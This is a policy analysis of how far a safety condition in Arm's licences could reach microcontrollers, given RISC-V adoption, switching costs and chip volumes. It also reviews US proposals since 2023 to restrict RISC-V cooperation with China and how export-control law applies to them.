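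Arm counts cars separately, and its share there was 40.8%. It was strongest in entertainment and driver assistance, which use large processors, so its share of the microcontrollers that run engines and windows was probably lower. TechInsights nonetheless calls Arm dominant in cars, perhaps because it counts only licensed cores, while Arm's percentage also includes chips whose makers design their own cores.

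Arm accounts for about 57% of the money spent across the two markets, but a licence condition applies to chips, and one expensive camera processor brings in as much money as dozens of cheap motor controllers. Tan and colleagues' figure, given earlier, of 4.4 billion Cortex-M chips in one quarter of 2020 comes to 17.6 billion a year at that rate. Dividing that by Mitchell's 25.6 billion microcontrollers of all kinds a year gives Arm a share of roughly 69%. This is probably too high, because some Cortex-M cores sit inside radio or touchscreen chips that nobody sells as microcontrollers.

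Arm (2026) also gives a much bolder figure on a slide, "7X" all non-Arm CPUs combined. If this compares the number of processors shipped, Arm's share would be 88%, but the slide gives no unit and is not specific to microcontrollers. For microcontrollers, 60% is a reasonable working figure.

### Chips that never needed Arm

The remaining 40% or so use RISC-V or one of many older instruction sets. Intel introduced the 8051 in 1980, and several companies still sell microcontrollers that run its programs. It handles data eight bits at a time, which is enough to read a button or switch a heater on and off. Microchip sells the PIC and AVR families, Renesas has the RL78, and Texas Instruments has the MSP430. None of these chips needs a licence from Arm, so a condition in Arm's licences would not apply to them.

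A safety rule that works through Arm's licences would miss many of the car chips whose failure could kill someone. Infineon is the largest microcontroller maker, with 23.2% of worldwide revenue in 2025, and heise online's *RISC-V for cars* puts its share of the automotive market at almost 29%. Its AURIX chips control engines, brakes and stability systems, and until now Infineon has built them around its own TriCore design rather than an Arm core.

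Chipmakers with their own cores also have an alternative to Arm that doesn't depend on RISC-V. If Renesas disliked a new Arm licence term, it could base a simple appliance controller on its own RL78 core, for which it already has tools and customers.

### From Arm's share to the condition's reach

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 60% of microcontrollers use Arm cores, that half of those come under licences Arm can still change, and that 70% of the makers affected accept the condition and stay. The share of microcontrollers covered is then:

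0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21, or 21%

The evidence suggests that "half" is too high for the next few years. Jason Child, Arm's chief financial officer, told investors in March 2026 that signed contracts already set the rates for 70% of the royalties Arm expects between 2027 and 2031. The proportion was 65% for "edge" devices, which include phones, appliances and industrial equipment, leaving 35% open, and 95% for cars and robots, leaving 5% open.

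These percentages measure royalties, not chips, and a contract that fixes the royalty might still allow Arm to change other terms. But a customer that has negotiated a price for years ahead is unlikely to have left Arm free to add a costly obligation. The 35% may also be too high for microcontrollers. Child attributes the lower coverage in edge devices to the fast design cycles of consumer electronics, and a pump controller is redesigned much less often than a phone. Arm said in its prospectus that some of its products still earned royalties 25 years after it developed them.

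Chinese licences may be easier to change than others, at least on paper. According to Arm, Arm China must sublicense designs on Arm's model terms unless Arm consents to changes. Arm can also withdraw an obsolete design from new sublicensing, although companies that already have a sublicence keep it. Arm could therefore put the condition into new Chinese contracts, but it would still have trouble checking whether the chips complied.

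The table uses Arm's own figures, where they exist, in place of the illustrative inputs. The proportions staying with Arm are guesses in every row. The last row is entirely guesswork and describes a hypothetical future in which most old contracts have expired but more designers have left Arm.

| Case | On Arm | Licence can change | Stay | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 60% | 50% | 70% | 21% |
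| Embedded chips, to 2031 | 64.5% | 35% | 70% | 16% |
| Car chips, to 2031 | 40.8% | 5% | 95% | 2% |
| All microcontrollers, late 2030s | 50% | 80% | 60% | 24% |

Arm has very little to bargain with when dealing with car chip makers until their current contracts run out, because nearly all their royalties are already under contract. This is the most surprising result, since car chip makers are the least likely to leave Arm and would otherwise seem the best customers on whom to impose a condition.

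Simple multiplication probably overstates the condition's coverage, for two reasons. A maker whose licence is open is often choosing the core for a new chip, which is when switching costs least, so a smaller share of these makers may stay with Arm than in the industry as a whole. The 70% of makers that stay may also ship less than 70% of the chips. If the 30% that left made half of the affected chips, coverage in the first row would fall from 21% to 15%.

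New designs also reach finished products slowly. If Arm attached the condition only to its next core, the first chips subject to the condition might be four to six years away, and customers would have that long to prepare an alternative.

### What keeps designers on Arm

Software is the main reason for chipmakers to stay with Arm. Arm counts more than 22 million software developers working with its technology, though many of them write for phones and servers rather than microcontrollers. The code that a microcontroller's maker supplies with it matters more, such as drivers for the timers, a small operating system and a library of motor-control routines. Most of this code is written in C, which a compiler can translate for RISC-V. Code that responds to urgent signals or depends on exact timing often needs rewriting, and all the code needs testing again.

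Development tools and engineers' experience are also tied to the instruction set. In 2023 more than 1,000 companies were developing products to go with Arm's technology. Engineers who have used the same debugger for ten years work more slowly with a new one. A company that switches also has to maintain both sets of tools while the old chips are still on sale.

Safety certification adds years to switching processors in braking and steering systems. Manufacturers of certified industrial equipment face a similar problem, because replacing the processor can mean repeating much of the safety assessment for the whole machine.

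Equipment makers also like to have a second source, meaning another company that can supply a similar chip if the first runs short. A maker using a Cortex-M microcontroller from NXP can switch to one from STMicroelectronics and keep the instruction set and many of the tools. RISC-V could eventually offer even more choice, but for now few large chip makers sell general-purpose RISC-V microcontrollers, and those on sale don't all have the same extensions.

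Arm says in its filing for the year to March 2025 that it can be difficult for a new architecture to displace one that already has a supporting ecosystem. It lists connected devices among the markets where it has a large share.

The protection is much weaker for a chip sold with its software already loaded, like Renesas's RISC-V motor controller, because Renesas and its design houses do the extra work once and can spread the cost over every chip they sell.

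### When a chip maker would leave

A chip maker that accepts the condition pays Arm's royalty and the cost of the safety circuit on every chip. One that leaves pays once to switch and then pays for a RISC-V core, and can omit the circuit. If cost is all that matters, it leaves when:

V(a + s) > F + Vr

Here V is the number of chips it expects to sell over the product's lifetime, a is Arm's royalty per chip, s is the cost of the safety circuit per chip, F is the one-off cost of switching, and r is the cost of the RISC-V core per chip.

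Suppose the maker expects to sell 50 million chips (V), Arm's royalty is 1 cent per chip (a), the RISC-V core costs 0.5 cents per chip (r) and switching costs $1.5 million (F). Without a safety circuit, staying with Arm costs $500,000 and moving to RISC-V costs $1.75 million in total, so the maker stays. Each cent that the circuit adds per chip (s) raises the cost of staying by $500,000, so the maker leaves if the circuit costs more than 2.5 cents. In general, the maker leaves when s exceeds F/V + r − a.

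Arm's royalty is the easiest of these inputs to estimate. Arm put its royalties at about 1.7% of the value of the chips containing its technology in its prospectus. Dividing Omdia's $22.1 billion by Mitchell's 25.6 billion chips gives an average microcontroller price of about 86 cents, and 1.7% of that is 1.5 cents. The figures come from different years and the royalty rate is an average that includes phone chips, but 1 cent was evidently a sensible guess.

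The cost of a RISC-V core is less certain. GraphicSpeak's *JPR releases Q1'26 RISC-V Market Update* (2026) describes licensing individual RISC-V cores as a low-fee business but gives no price. A free core such as Ibex costs nothing per chip, but the maker does more of the testing, which raises F.

F is the hardest to estimate. In the example, $1.5 million would pay for ten engineers for a year at $150,000 each. F should count only the work that a new Arm chip would not have needed, minus any Arm licence fee that the maker saves, plus sales lost because customers don't want to rewrite their own software. Those lost sales could easily be the largest part.

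The next table applies the formula to three kinds of chip. The 10-cent price is for WCH's cheapest RISC-V microcontroller, and the average price and 1.7% royalty come from the sources above. The car chip's volume is the most that Great Wall's five-year plan for the M100 would require. The other figures are assumptions.

| | Cheap appliance chip | Average chip | Car chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 cents | 86 cents | $3 |
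| Lifetime volume (V) | 500 million | 50 million | 42.5 million |
| Arm's royalty (a) | 0.17 cents | 1.5 cents | 5.1 cents |
| RISC-V core (r) | 0 | 0.5 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Cost of switching (F) | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $15 million |
| Leaves if the circuit costs more than | 0.13 cents | 2 cents | 33 cents |

A safety circuit that cost one cent would drive the maker of the cheap appliance chip away from Arm, but not the other two makers. A discount wouldn't win that maker back, because even if Arm waived the whole royalty, the highest circuit cost it would accept would rise only from 0.13 to 0.3 cents. Arm earns too little from each cheap chip to pay for the circuit itself, so somebody else, probably a government, would have to.

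A company with many products has a further reason to leave Arm, because it can reuse much of the work of switching. Suppose it sells ten chips like the average one, 50 million of each, and switching costs $1.5 million for the first but only $300,000 for each of the other nine. The total is $4.2 million for 500 million chips, or 0.84 cents per chip. Adding 0.5 cents for the RISC-V core brings this to 1.34 cents, which is less than the Arm royalty of 1.5 cents, so switching saves money even without the cost of a safety circuit. Yet most microcontroller makers have stayed with Arm, which suggests that their customers' attachment to existing software makes switching much more expensive than these figures allow.

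A maker with a perpetual licence for an old Arm core can also avoid the condition by staying on that core, and its F is close to zero. For a simple appliance, staying on the old core may be more attractive than moving to RISC-V.

### The condition would keep the chips that need it least

The best argument for using Arm's licences is that makers of car and industrial parts are slow to switch architectures. Wasson, who sells RISC-V cores to carmakers, points out that a vehicle platform can stay in production for more than ten years and that its software needs maintenance until the last car is scrapped. Few companies would redo all that software work to save a few cents on a chip. If Arm imposed a condition on these companies when their present contracts ran out, it could last for decades.

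But many of these customers already want secure boot. If a carmaker would insist on the circuit whichever core the chip used, the chipmaker pays for it either way, so the licence condition gives it no reason to switch from Arm to RISC-V. The condition also doesn't make that chip any safer. Switching saves money only for chipmakers that would omit the circuit if they were free to, and those are the ones a regulator most wants to reach.

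The 21% in the illustration is therefore an upper limit on the share of microcontrollers that the condition would change. If half of the covered chips would have had secure boot anyway, the condition would add it to only about one microcontroller in ten. Some of those additions would still be worthwhile. A factory controller whose maker omitted secure boot to save 5 cents might well keep its Arm core, because recertifying the machine with a different core would cost far more.

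Slow switching can also work against Arm. *Infineon's first RISC-V automotive MCU is built for a decade-plus production run* (Liu, 2026) describes a RISC-V platform meant for cars, robots and industrial equipment. A manufacturer that chooses it for a model launched in 2030 will probably still be buying it in 2040, and no licence condition Arm adds in the meantime will affect those chips.

### Western chip makers are moving too

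There is good evidence that companies outside China are also adopting RISC-V, which could make Arm's condition less effective in the rest of the world. Bosch, Infineon, Nordic Semiconductor, NXP and Qualcomm set up Quintauris, a company in Munich that promotes RISC-V and works on common standards for it, in December 2023. STMicroelectronics became the sixth owner in 2024.

Three of those owners, Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics, are among the five largest microcontroller makers. The other two are Renesas, which already sells RISC-V chips, and Microchip. Design And Reuse's *Quintauris and Microchip Technology join forces to grow RISC-V® adoption* reports that Microchip is working with Quintauris to increase RISC-V adoption. The five have about 80% of the market by revenue, so nearly every big supplier has at least begun to prepare an alternative to Arm.

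Quintauris is also working with Nuclei, the Chinese core vendor, on RT-Europa, Quintauris's profile for real-time control in cars, according to Design And Reuse's *Quintauris and Nuclei Cooperate to Ensure Automotive Real-Time RISCV Readiness with RT-Europa*. If several companies built chips to the same profile, carmakers could move software between them more easily, and Arm would lose some of its advantage in offering alternative suppliers.

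Infineon has gone furthest with RISC-V among Quintauris's owners. Its AURIX RC1 family will have up to 12 cores per chip and is meant for uses up to ASIL-D, the strictest safety level for cars. This weakens the idea that Arm's position in certified parts is secure. Jon Peddie Research's *Infineon’s RISC-V AURIX platform is a major win for MIPS and GlobalFoundries* (2026) reports that the cores come from MIPS.

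RC1 is partly a way for customers to leave Arm, as well as a replacement for TriCore. Arm would lose nothing if RC1 replaced only TriCore, but Infineon is also preparing tools, some of them using AI, to help customers move their software from its Traveo chips, which Infineon (2025) lists among its Arm-based families. If the tools work, they will also reduce F for other customers considering the same move.

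Renesas has been more cautious. Moyer's *MCUs Moving to RISC-V* describes Renesas's RZ/Five as the first general-purpose chip from a mainstream supplier with RISC-V as the main processor that customers program. Yet three years after launching its RISC-V motor controller, Renesas was still introducing new motor controllers with Arm cores. It seems to be adding RISC-V to its range, as many Chinese companies do, and the other large suppliers may do the same.

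Chinese demand explains part of this Western interest. Moyer notes that RISC-V is attractive for chips sold in China because it is free from export restrictions, and the Chinese carmaker Chery will be one of the first users of RC1. Infineon developed RC1 partly for Chinese customers, but it can sell the same chip in Germany or Brazil, which gives customers outside China a way to avoid Arm's terms too.

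Arm already warns investors that its decision to sell complete chips of its own may lead customers who see it as a rival to look for other architectures. A compulsory safety circuit could provoke the same response. Because there are so few large suppliers, losing even one would greatly reduce the condition's coverage. If a company that made a fifth of the affected chips left, on top of the departures the illustration already assumes, the proportion staying would fall from 70% to 50% and the condition would cover 15% of microcontrollers.

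## What has been proposed to restrict cooperation on RISC-V?

Since 2023, members of the US Congress have asked the Commerce Department several times to restrict how Americans work with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. The broadest request would have required an export licence for any such work. The narrowest concerned projects that are partly governed by blacklisted Chinese firms. As of early December 2026, neither had led to any known rule or law. The lawmakers wanted to slow China's chip industry, and none of them asked for safety circuitry.

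### The first demands, October 2023

Four lawmakers made the first demands in statements to Reuters, whose report was carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. They were Republicans Mike Gallagher and Michael McCaul, who chaired the House committees on China and foreign affairs respectively, and senators Marco Rubio, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat.

Gallagher made the most specific request, asking the Commerce Department to "require any American person or company to receive an export license" before engaging with Chinese entities on RISC-V. Taken literally, this requirement would have meant that an engineer in California needed a licence to review a draft extension with a colleague from Alibaba, and that SiFive needed one to sell a core to a Chinese maker of washing machine chips.

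McCaul wanted BIS to act and said he would pursue legislation if it didn't. He accused the Chinese Communist Party of "abusing RISC-V" to get around American dominance of the intellectual property behind chip design. Rubio called for broader export controls without saying what they should cover. Warner feared that export law was not equipped for open-source technology of any kind, including AI, and thought "a dramatic paradigm shift" was necessary. Two years later, he made a much more modest request.

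A Commerce spokesperson replied only that BIS constantly reviews technology and threats. RISC-V International objected. Its chief executive, Calista Redmond, said that no single company or country controls the standard, according to Tom's Hardware's *US investigates China's access to RISC-V*.

### The letter of 1 November 2023

Eighteen lawmakers then wrote to Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary. Thirteen were Republicans and five were Democrats, and all except Rubio sat in the House. Gallagher signed, but McCaul and Warner did not. The signed letter, from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023), gives several pieces of evidence that China was using RISC-V to escape US controls:

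- Chinese membership of RISC-V International had grown dramatically since 2018, just as the United States began tightening its controls on Chinese chip companies.
- Ni Guangnan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering had linked RISC-V to China's wish for "technological self-reliance".
- A Chinese industry association had set up a RISC-V committee whose leading members included HiSilicon and the National University of Defense Technology, both on the Entity List.
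- Biren, a Chinese AI chip company also on the Entity List, was reportedly working with RISC-V.
- China had reportedly accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022.

The last of these is poorly supported for 2022, because the letter takes it from an article by Ni, who promotes RISC-V, but it was probably about right by 2024. The industry committee is better evidence because it shows that organisations under US sanctions had a formal role in China's RISC-V work.

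The letter is weakest on the claim most important to its request, that American engineers' expertise reaches China through their work with RISC-V International. It says that much of the organization's work "is said to involve" American engineers, but it doesn't identify any particular know-how that a Chinese company got this way and could not have read in a public document.

The lawmakers asked the Commerce Department to require Americans to get a licence before engaging with China on RISC-V "or other instruction set architecture". The department would use its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on exports of civilian technology. The lawmakers expected licence applications to show the government who was working with whom, and refusals to stop companies from passing on expertise.

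The words about other instruction sets would make the request very broad. It could cover an American engineer at Arm helping a Chinese customer with a Cortex-M core, which is unrelated to open standards. The letter as published in the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Gallagher, Rubio, Select Committee Members Urge Sec. Raimondo to Safeguard American Chip* (2023) omits those words. It also states the purpose more explicitly, describing Western dominance of chip design as "a chokepoint that the United States has leveraged".

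The letter ended with five questions, which the lawmakers wanted answered by 1 December:

1. How does the administration plan to stop China from dominating RISC-V and using that position against US national and economic security?
2. What security risks does the spread of RISC-V pose, and how do current policies on open-source technology in sensitive systems address them?
3. How is the administration working with US companies on these risks?
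4. How could it use Executive Order 14017, an order on supply chains, against risks to cybersecurity and US industry?
5. How would Chinese dominance in RISC-V hardware affect the security of connected devices and their use in critical infrastructure?

The fifth question comes closest to addressing microcontrollers, which run most connected devices and much of the equipment in water and power systems. But it is about who makes the chips, while a regulator interested in safety circuitry would ask what a chip in a pump should be able to run, whoever made it.

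### Commerce's answer, April 2024

The Commerce Department answered in mid-April 2024, more than four months after the deadline. It said it was "working to review potential risks" and assessing whether it had suitable powers to deal with them, according to *US reviews risks of China’s use of RISC-V chip technology* (2024), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today. The passages Reuters quotes do not address the question about connected devices.

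Commerce also said it would have to be careful not to harm US companies in international groups working on RISC-V. Earlier controls on 5G technology had already made it harder for American firms to take part in standards bodies with Chinese members. Export Compliance Daily's *Expect US Export Control 'Crackdown' on Open Source Tech, Consultant Says* (2025) reports that after Huawei was added to the Entity List, American companies told BIS they feared that sharing information in those bodies would break the law, and eventually obtained an exemption for standards work.

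The consultant in that headline is Ansgar Baums, an adviser at the Berlin firm Sinolytics. In April 2025 he predicted an "imminent" crackdown by a different route. He said RISC-V escapes ordinary export controls, but the US government could put RISC-V's main Chinese contributors on the Entity List, and American companies would then stop working on projects with them. Baums opposes such controls and was warning the industry. He thought it would be "pretty easy to do", though Huawei has been on the list since 2019 and still takes part in RISC-V International.

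### Warner's narrower request, September 2025

Warner returned to the subject on 30 September 2025 in a letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Warner (2025) accepts much of what supporters of restrictions had left out in 2023. He says that open-source technology has been vital to American innovation, that BIS has historically treated most of it as outside the export rules, and that RISC-V "holds great promise" for chip designers in the United States and allied countries.

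He objects to who governs some of these projects. He says Chinese firms hold nearly half the seats on RISC-V International's board and points out that two of them, Huawei and the processor designer Phytium, are on the Entity List. He has similar concerns about three bodies unrelated to microcontrollers, including the foundation that oversees PyTorch, a widely used AI programming tool. *Warner Pushes Trump Administration to Address U.S. Companies Enabling PRC Technology Advances* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025) argues that BIS should keep exempting most open source, but that some corporate membership bodies are open in name only and "more closely resemble economic cartels".

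Warner asked BIS to examine these organisations more closely, especially where Chinese firms help to govern them. He also asked it to draw up a list of open-source and open-standards bodies in important technologies, with guidance for US companies on whether to join them and whether to use what they produce. Finally, he asked it to consider using its "deemed export" authority where US firms contribute to projects that listed companies help to govern.

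US rules treat an American who reveals controlled technology to a foreign national as exporting it to that person's country, even if both are in the United States. This is called a deemed export. Warner seems to suggest that BIS could treat an American company's contribution to a shared project similarly when a firm like Huawei sits on the project's board. His suggestion covers firms on the Entity List and the Denied Persons List, which names people and companies that BIS has barred from US exports.

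The two letters would treat the same work by a US company very differently. On a plain reading:

| What the US company does | Letter of November 2023 | Warner's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts an extension with Chinese engineers at RISC-V International | Needs a licence | May need a licence |
| Sells a core to a Chinese motor-chip maker that is not on a list | Needs a licence | Not addressed |
| Works with Chinese engineers on a free core that no listed firm helps to govern | Needs a licence | Not addressed |
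| Uses the published specification by itself | No licence | Possible guidance |

Under Warner's approach, a project could avoid the controls by removing listed firms from its board. That may be what he wants, since his complaint is about their influence. Removing them would do little to address the 2023 lawmakers' complaint, because Huawei's engineers could still read everything the project publishes without having a vote.

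### The case for restriction

The case for restrictions starts from the fact that the US government can sometimes stop a Chinese company from getting a Western processor design, as with Arm's fastest server cores. Warner's letter describes Chinese firms commercialising RISC-V without needing an American or British licence "that could be withheld by BIS". By this reasoning, each product that moves to RISC-V slightly reduces the US government's ability to block access to processor designs.

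CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that Chinese designers find RISC-V particularly attractive because they want to rely less on foreign chip technology. It also notes that the recent export controls focus on AI chips.

The second part of the argument is that Americans are speeding up the alternative. An instruction set is only useful with good cores, compilers, software and test tools, and American companies help to build all of these. On this view, it is not too late to act even though the specification is public. Chinese designers would still have the 40 basic instructions, but they would get less help turning them into a competitive product.

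Warner also argues that American firms promoted open standards partly to avoid paying licence fees to other American or allied firms, or to depend on them less, and that this created the conditions for Chinese breakthroughs. A company keeps what it saves on royalties, while the strategic harm falls on the whole country. If Warner is right about that harm, companies can't be expected to hold back voluntarily, and only the government can make them.

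The argument is much stronger for server processors than for microcontrollers, because Chinese companies can usually get Cortex-M cores without a US export licence. If a Chinese pump maker moves to RISC-V, the United States loses very little of the leverage these lawmakers want to protect. A safety regulator working through Arm would lose considerably more, because it would be relying on Arm's licence for ordinary sales.

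### Newspaper advocates and compromised chips

Two opinion articles made the case to a wider audience in late 2025. In October, Jared Whitley called in The Washington Times (2025) for wider export controls to keep American companies from helping China's RISC-V industry, reviews of RISC-V hardware in critical supply chains, and investment in "secure alternatives". David Hursey made similar requests in The American Spectator's *America’s Strategic Blind Spot in the Global Chip Race*, but asked for "secure, licensable" alternatives. That wording would suit Arm and other companies that license proprietary designs.

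Neither author's published biography mentions a client or employer in the chip industry. Whitley's biography lists work in the White House, the Senate and the defence industry. Hursey is an economic development director in North Carolina and previously worked on Capitol Hill and on political campaigns.

Both articles report that Chinese state agencies and research institutes invested at least $50 million in RISC-V projects from 2018 to 2023, that start-ups raised more than $1.1 billion, and that Chinese organisations filed about 2,500 related patents. Hursey credits the investment figure to Reuters, so the two articles shouldn't count as separate evidence. The state investment is modest, at a little over $8 million a year, although $50 million is a minimum and the total could be much higher.

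Both authors also point to Nvidia's 2025 plan to make CUDA, its software for programming graphics processors, work with RISC-V processors. This is a better example of American help than anything in the 2023 letter, because Chinese designers of large RISC-V processors could benefit from software that Nvidia pays to develop. The plan makes no difference to motor controllers, which don't need CUDA.

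Whitley and Hursey go further than the lawmakers in warning about the chips themselves. Both imagine Beijing gaining access to a power grid or a weapon through a compromised RISC-V chip, but neither describes a case in which this has happened. Such a hidden weakness would be in the circuits or the firmware, so a Chinese manufacturer could just as well put one in a chip with an Arm core. Reviewing hardware from untrusted suppliers may be sensible, but the instruction set is a poor guide to which chips need it.

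Hursey's closest reference to safety circuitry is his claim that Chinese firms can switch to RISC-V designs that "lack the necessary security controls". He doesn't say which controls, and the claim is too broad because Espressif's ESP32-C6, which has a RISC-V core, passed an independent security certification. His remedies would affect who can get technology and which hardware Americans buy, but none would require a Chinese chip maker to add a memory protection unit.

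### What followed, up to December 2026

BIS is not known to have replied publicly to Warner, and Commerce is not known to have published any conclusion from the review it announced in 2024. No bill of the kind McCaul threatened appears to have followed. Rubio became Secretary of State in January 2025, so at least one of the original four has since been able to argue for restrictions inside the government.

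BIS may have had little capacity for a new licensing scheme. In July 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) wrote to Kessler and the Commerce Secretary about reports that BIS had stopped issuing export licences on time and had failed to meaningfully update the Entity List. If those reports are right, Gallagher's scheme would have been close to a ban in practice, because an engineer can't wait months for permission to comment on a draft that others will finish in weeks.

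Commerce has instead acted on AI chips, issuing a rule on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely. John Moolenaar, who signed the 2023 letter and now chairs the committee behind it, praised the rule in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). His statement does not mention RISC-V.

Congress has been concentrating on AI chips too. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence authorisation act, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports. Congress has passed that act every year for decades, which makes it a good vehicle for bills that might otherwise stall. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says Scott was the last lawmaker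 whose approval was needed and names three bills:

| Bill | What it would restrict or require |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales of powerful AI chips to China and other countries of concern |
| Chip Security Act | Checks on whether exported AI chips have been diverted |
| MATCH Act | Sales and servicing of advanced chip-making equipment |

Neither the published definitions in the first bill nor the press accounts of all three bills mention RISC-V or open standards. The final text of the defence act had not yet appeared when Scott gave his approval, so late additions were possible.

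The US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would leave out most of what the 2023 letter was about. Its lead sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, signed that letter as a member of the House. The bill excludes chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, and separately excludes central processing units. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version that Brian Mast of Florida offered for the House defence bill in June, has the same exclusions. Both exclusions apply to a motor controller, and the second applies even to a fast RISC-V server processor.

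Microcontrollers are just as far from the performance thresholds. One threshold in the export rules is a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. If Renesas's 32-megahertz motor controller completed a 32-bit multiplication and an addition in every clock cycle, it would perform 64 million operations per second and score about 0.002, less than a two-millionth of the threshold.

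Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim and Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the MATCH Act in April. It would limit China's ability to make advanced chips, whatever their instruction set. *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, says the bill targets high-end manufacturing equipment. Microcontrollers mostly don't need such equipment.

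Only the Chip Security Act would require a security feature for the chips themselves, and only for AI chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), requires a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether a product has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism may be hardware, firmware or software, but periodic inspections of the buyer's premises also count, so an exporter might be able to comply without changing the chip.

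## Would restrictions on RISC-V cooperation be lawful and effective?

The US government could lawfully restrict some work that Americans do on RISC-V with Chinese companies. But its export rules don't apply to the published instruction set, and since 2024 they have barely applied to the meetings where engineers extend it. New restrictions would probably do little to slow China's microcontroller makers, who can already download the specification, a core and a compiler.

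### Publishing a specification

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which work in two steps. An exporter first checks whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that the regulations apply to it. If it is, the exporter then checks whether the type of item, its destination or its recipient triggers a licence requirement. The Entity List, which includes Huawei, applies at this second step. An American company therefore needs a licence to send Huawei anything subject to the EAR, but the listing doesn't restrict items outside the regulations.

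The US export regulations don't cover published information. Under *Part 734*, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the scope of the regulations, technology or software counts as published once somebody has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Posting it on an open website is enough. The exceptions are some encryption software and computer files for making guns. RISC-V International posts its manual online under a licence that lets anyone copy it, so an American may email it to Huawei without asking BIS. The same applies to the source files of a free core like VexRiscv.

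The regulations also exclude ordinary university courses and research that the researchers are free to publish. In 2023, Andrew Huang, an American who designs and sells electronics, wrote to the White House that he worried broad restrictions would scare teachers away from RISC-V. He posted the letter on his blog, bunniestudios, as *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*. His fear would come true only if BIS narrowed the exclusion for teaching. BIS could do so quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act lets it change the regulations without first asking for public comment, but it might then lose in court on free-speech grounds.

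### Attending a working group with a listed firm

A draft extension that a working group is still discussing may not count as published. BIS treats conversation, in the United States or abroad, as a way of releasing technology. A conversation with a foreign national inside the United States can therefore be a deemed export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Without an exemption, an American who explained an unpublished draft to a Huawei engineer on a video call could need a licence.

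The exemption came in July 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) took technology and software outside the EAR when people share them for work on a standard, on two conditions:

- The technology must be low-level. It qualifies if it isn't on the US control list, or if it is there only for anti-terrorism reasons. Some encryption technology also qualifies.
- The standard must already be public, or the participants must intend to publish it.

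The exemption applies no matter who is in the meeting, including firms on the Entity List. It covers drafting a standard, revising it and testing products against it. The exemption was still in force in August 2026.

RISC-V working groups fit these conditions well. They write specifications for publication, and the membership fee doesn't matter, because BIS told commenters that a standard still counts as published if any interested person could pay to join. A chip needs cryptography to check a signature during secure boot, and the encryption provision lets Americans discuss RISC-V instructions for that purpose with Huawei's engineers.

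An American engineer who told Huawei how her own company's core predicts the next instruction would have a much weaker case, since that is information about a product. But the loosely worded text also covers "implementing" and "applying" a standard, and a core vendor could argue that this includes selling Huawei a RISC-V core. A cautious vendor wouldn't rely on that argument, because BIS is very unlikely to have meant to let companies sell Huawei a large range of low-level products that follow some published standard.

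BIS would have to narrow its 2024 exemption before it could follow Senator Warner's suggestion to use its deemed-export authority when a listed firm helps to govern a project. A deemed export must involve technology subject to the EAR, and most RISC-V standards work no longer does. BIS could, for instance, exclude organisations with a listed firm on the board from the exemption. It could issue the guidance Warner requested on which bodies to join without changing the exemption.

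### Selling a core to a Chinese buyer

A commercial core is much easier to restrict. Its vendor gives the design files only to paying customers, who must keep them confidential, so the files aren't published. If SiFive sells a core from California, the EAR applies.

SiFive may still not need a licence. A core as simple as Andes's N22 most likely falls under the lowest tiers of control, because the stricter category for processor cores starts with features such as wide vector units, which a motor controller lacks. If so, an ordinary Chinese maker of washing machine chips could buy a similar core from an American vendor without a licence. Huawei could not, and a military buyer might not be able to either. The newest chip rule doesn't change this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it covers remote access to advanced AI chips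 and the design and manufacture of the most advanced semiconductors.

A vendor also needs to know who owns the buyer. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but it soon suspended the change for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, the restrictions on a listed parent generally don't apply to a subsidiary that isn't itself on the list.

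BIS could lawfully go further and require a licence for every sale of a RISC-V core to China, as Gallagher wanted. Controlling sales of a product is its normal work. But the requirement would apply to Andes in Taiwan, Codasip in Europe and Nuclei in China only if their cores contained enough US technology.

### Controls on people

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also restrict what Americans do even if they share no controlled technology, according to its *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). This power is narrower than it sounds, but CSET considers it the only clear way to keep American firms out of RISC-V standards work.

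eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, from the government's continuously updated online version of the regulations, gives the text as it stood in August 2026. An American needs a licence to support the development of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles in certain countries, or to support military intelligence in China. Support includes any service that the American knows may help. There is no general exception here for published information. An American who used the public RISC-V manual to teach chip design to a Chinese military-intelligence unit would therefore need a licence, and BIS would normally refuse it.

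These controls are harder to apply to civilian chip designers, because the statute ties the controls to weapons of mass destruction and to foreign military and intelligence services. To stop Americans from helping China make advanced chips, BIS got around this limit in October 2022 by announcing that such work could involve support for weapons of mass destruction.

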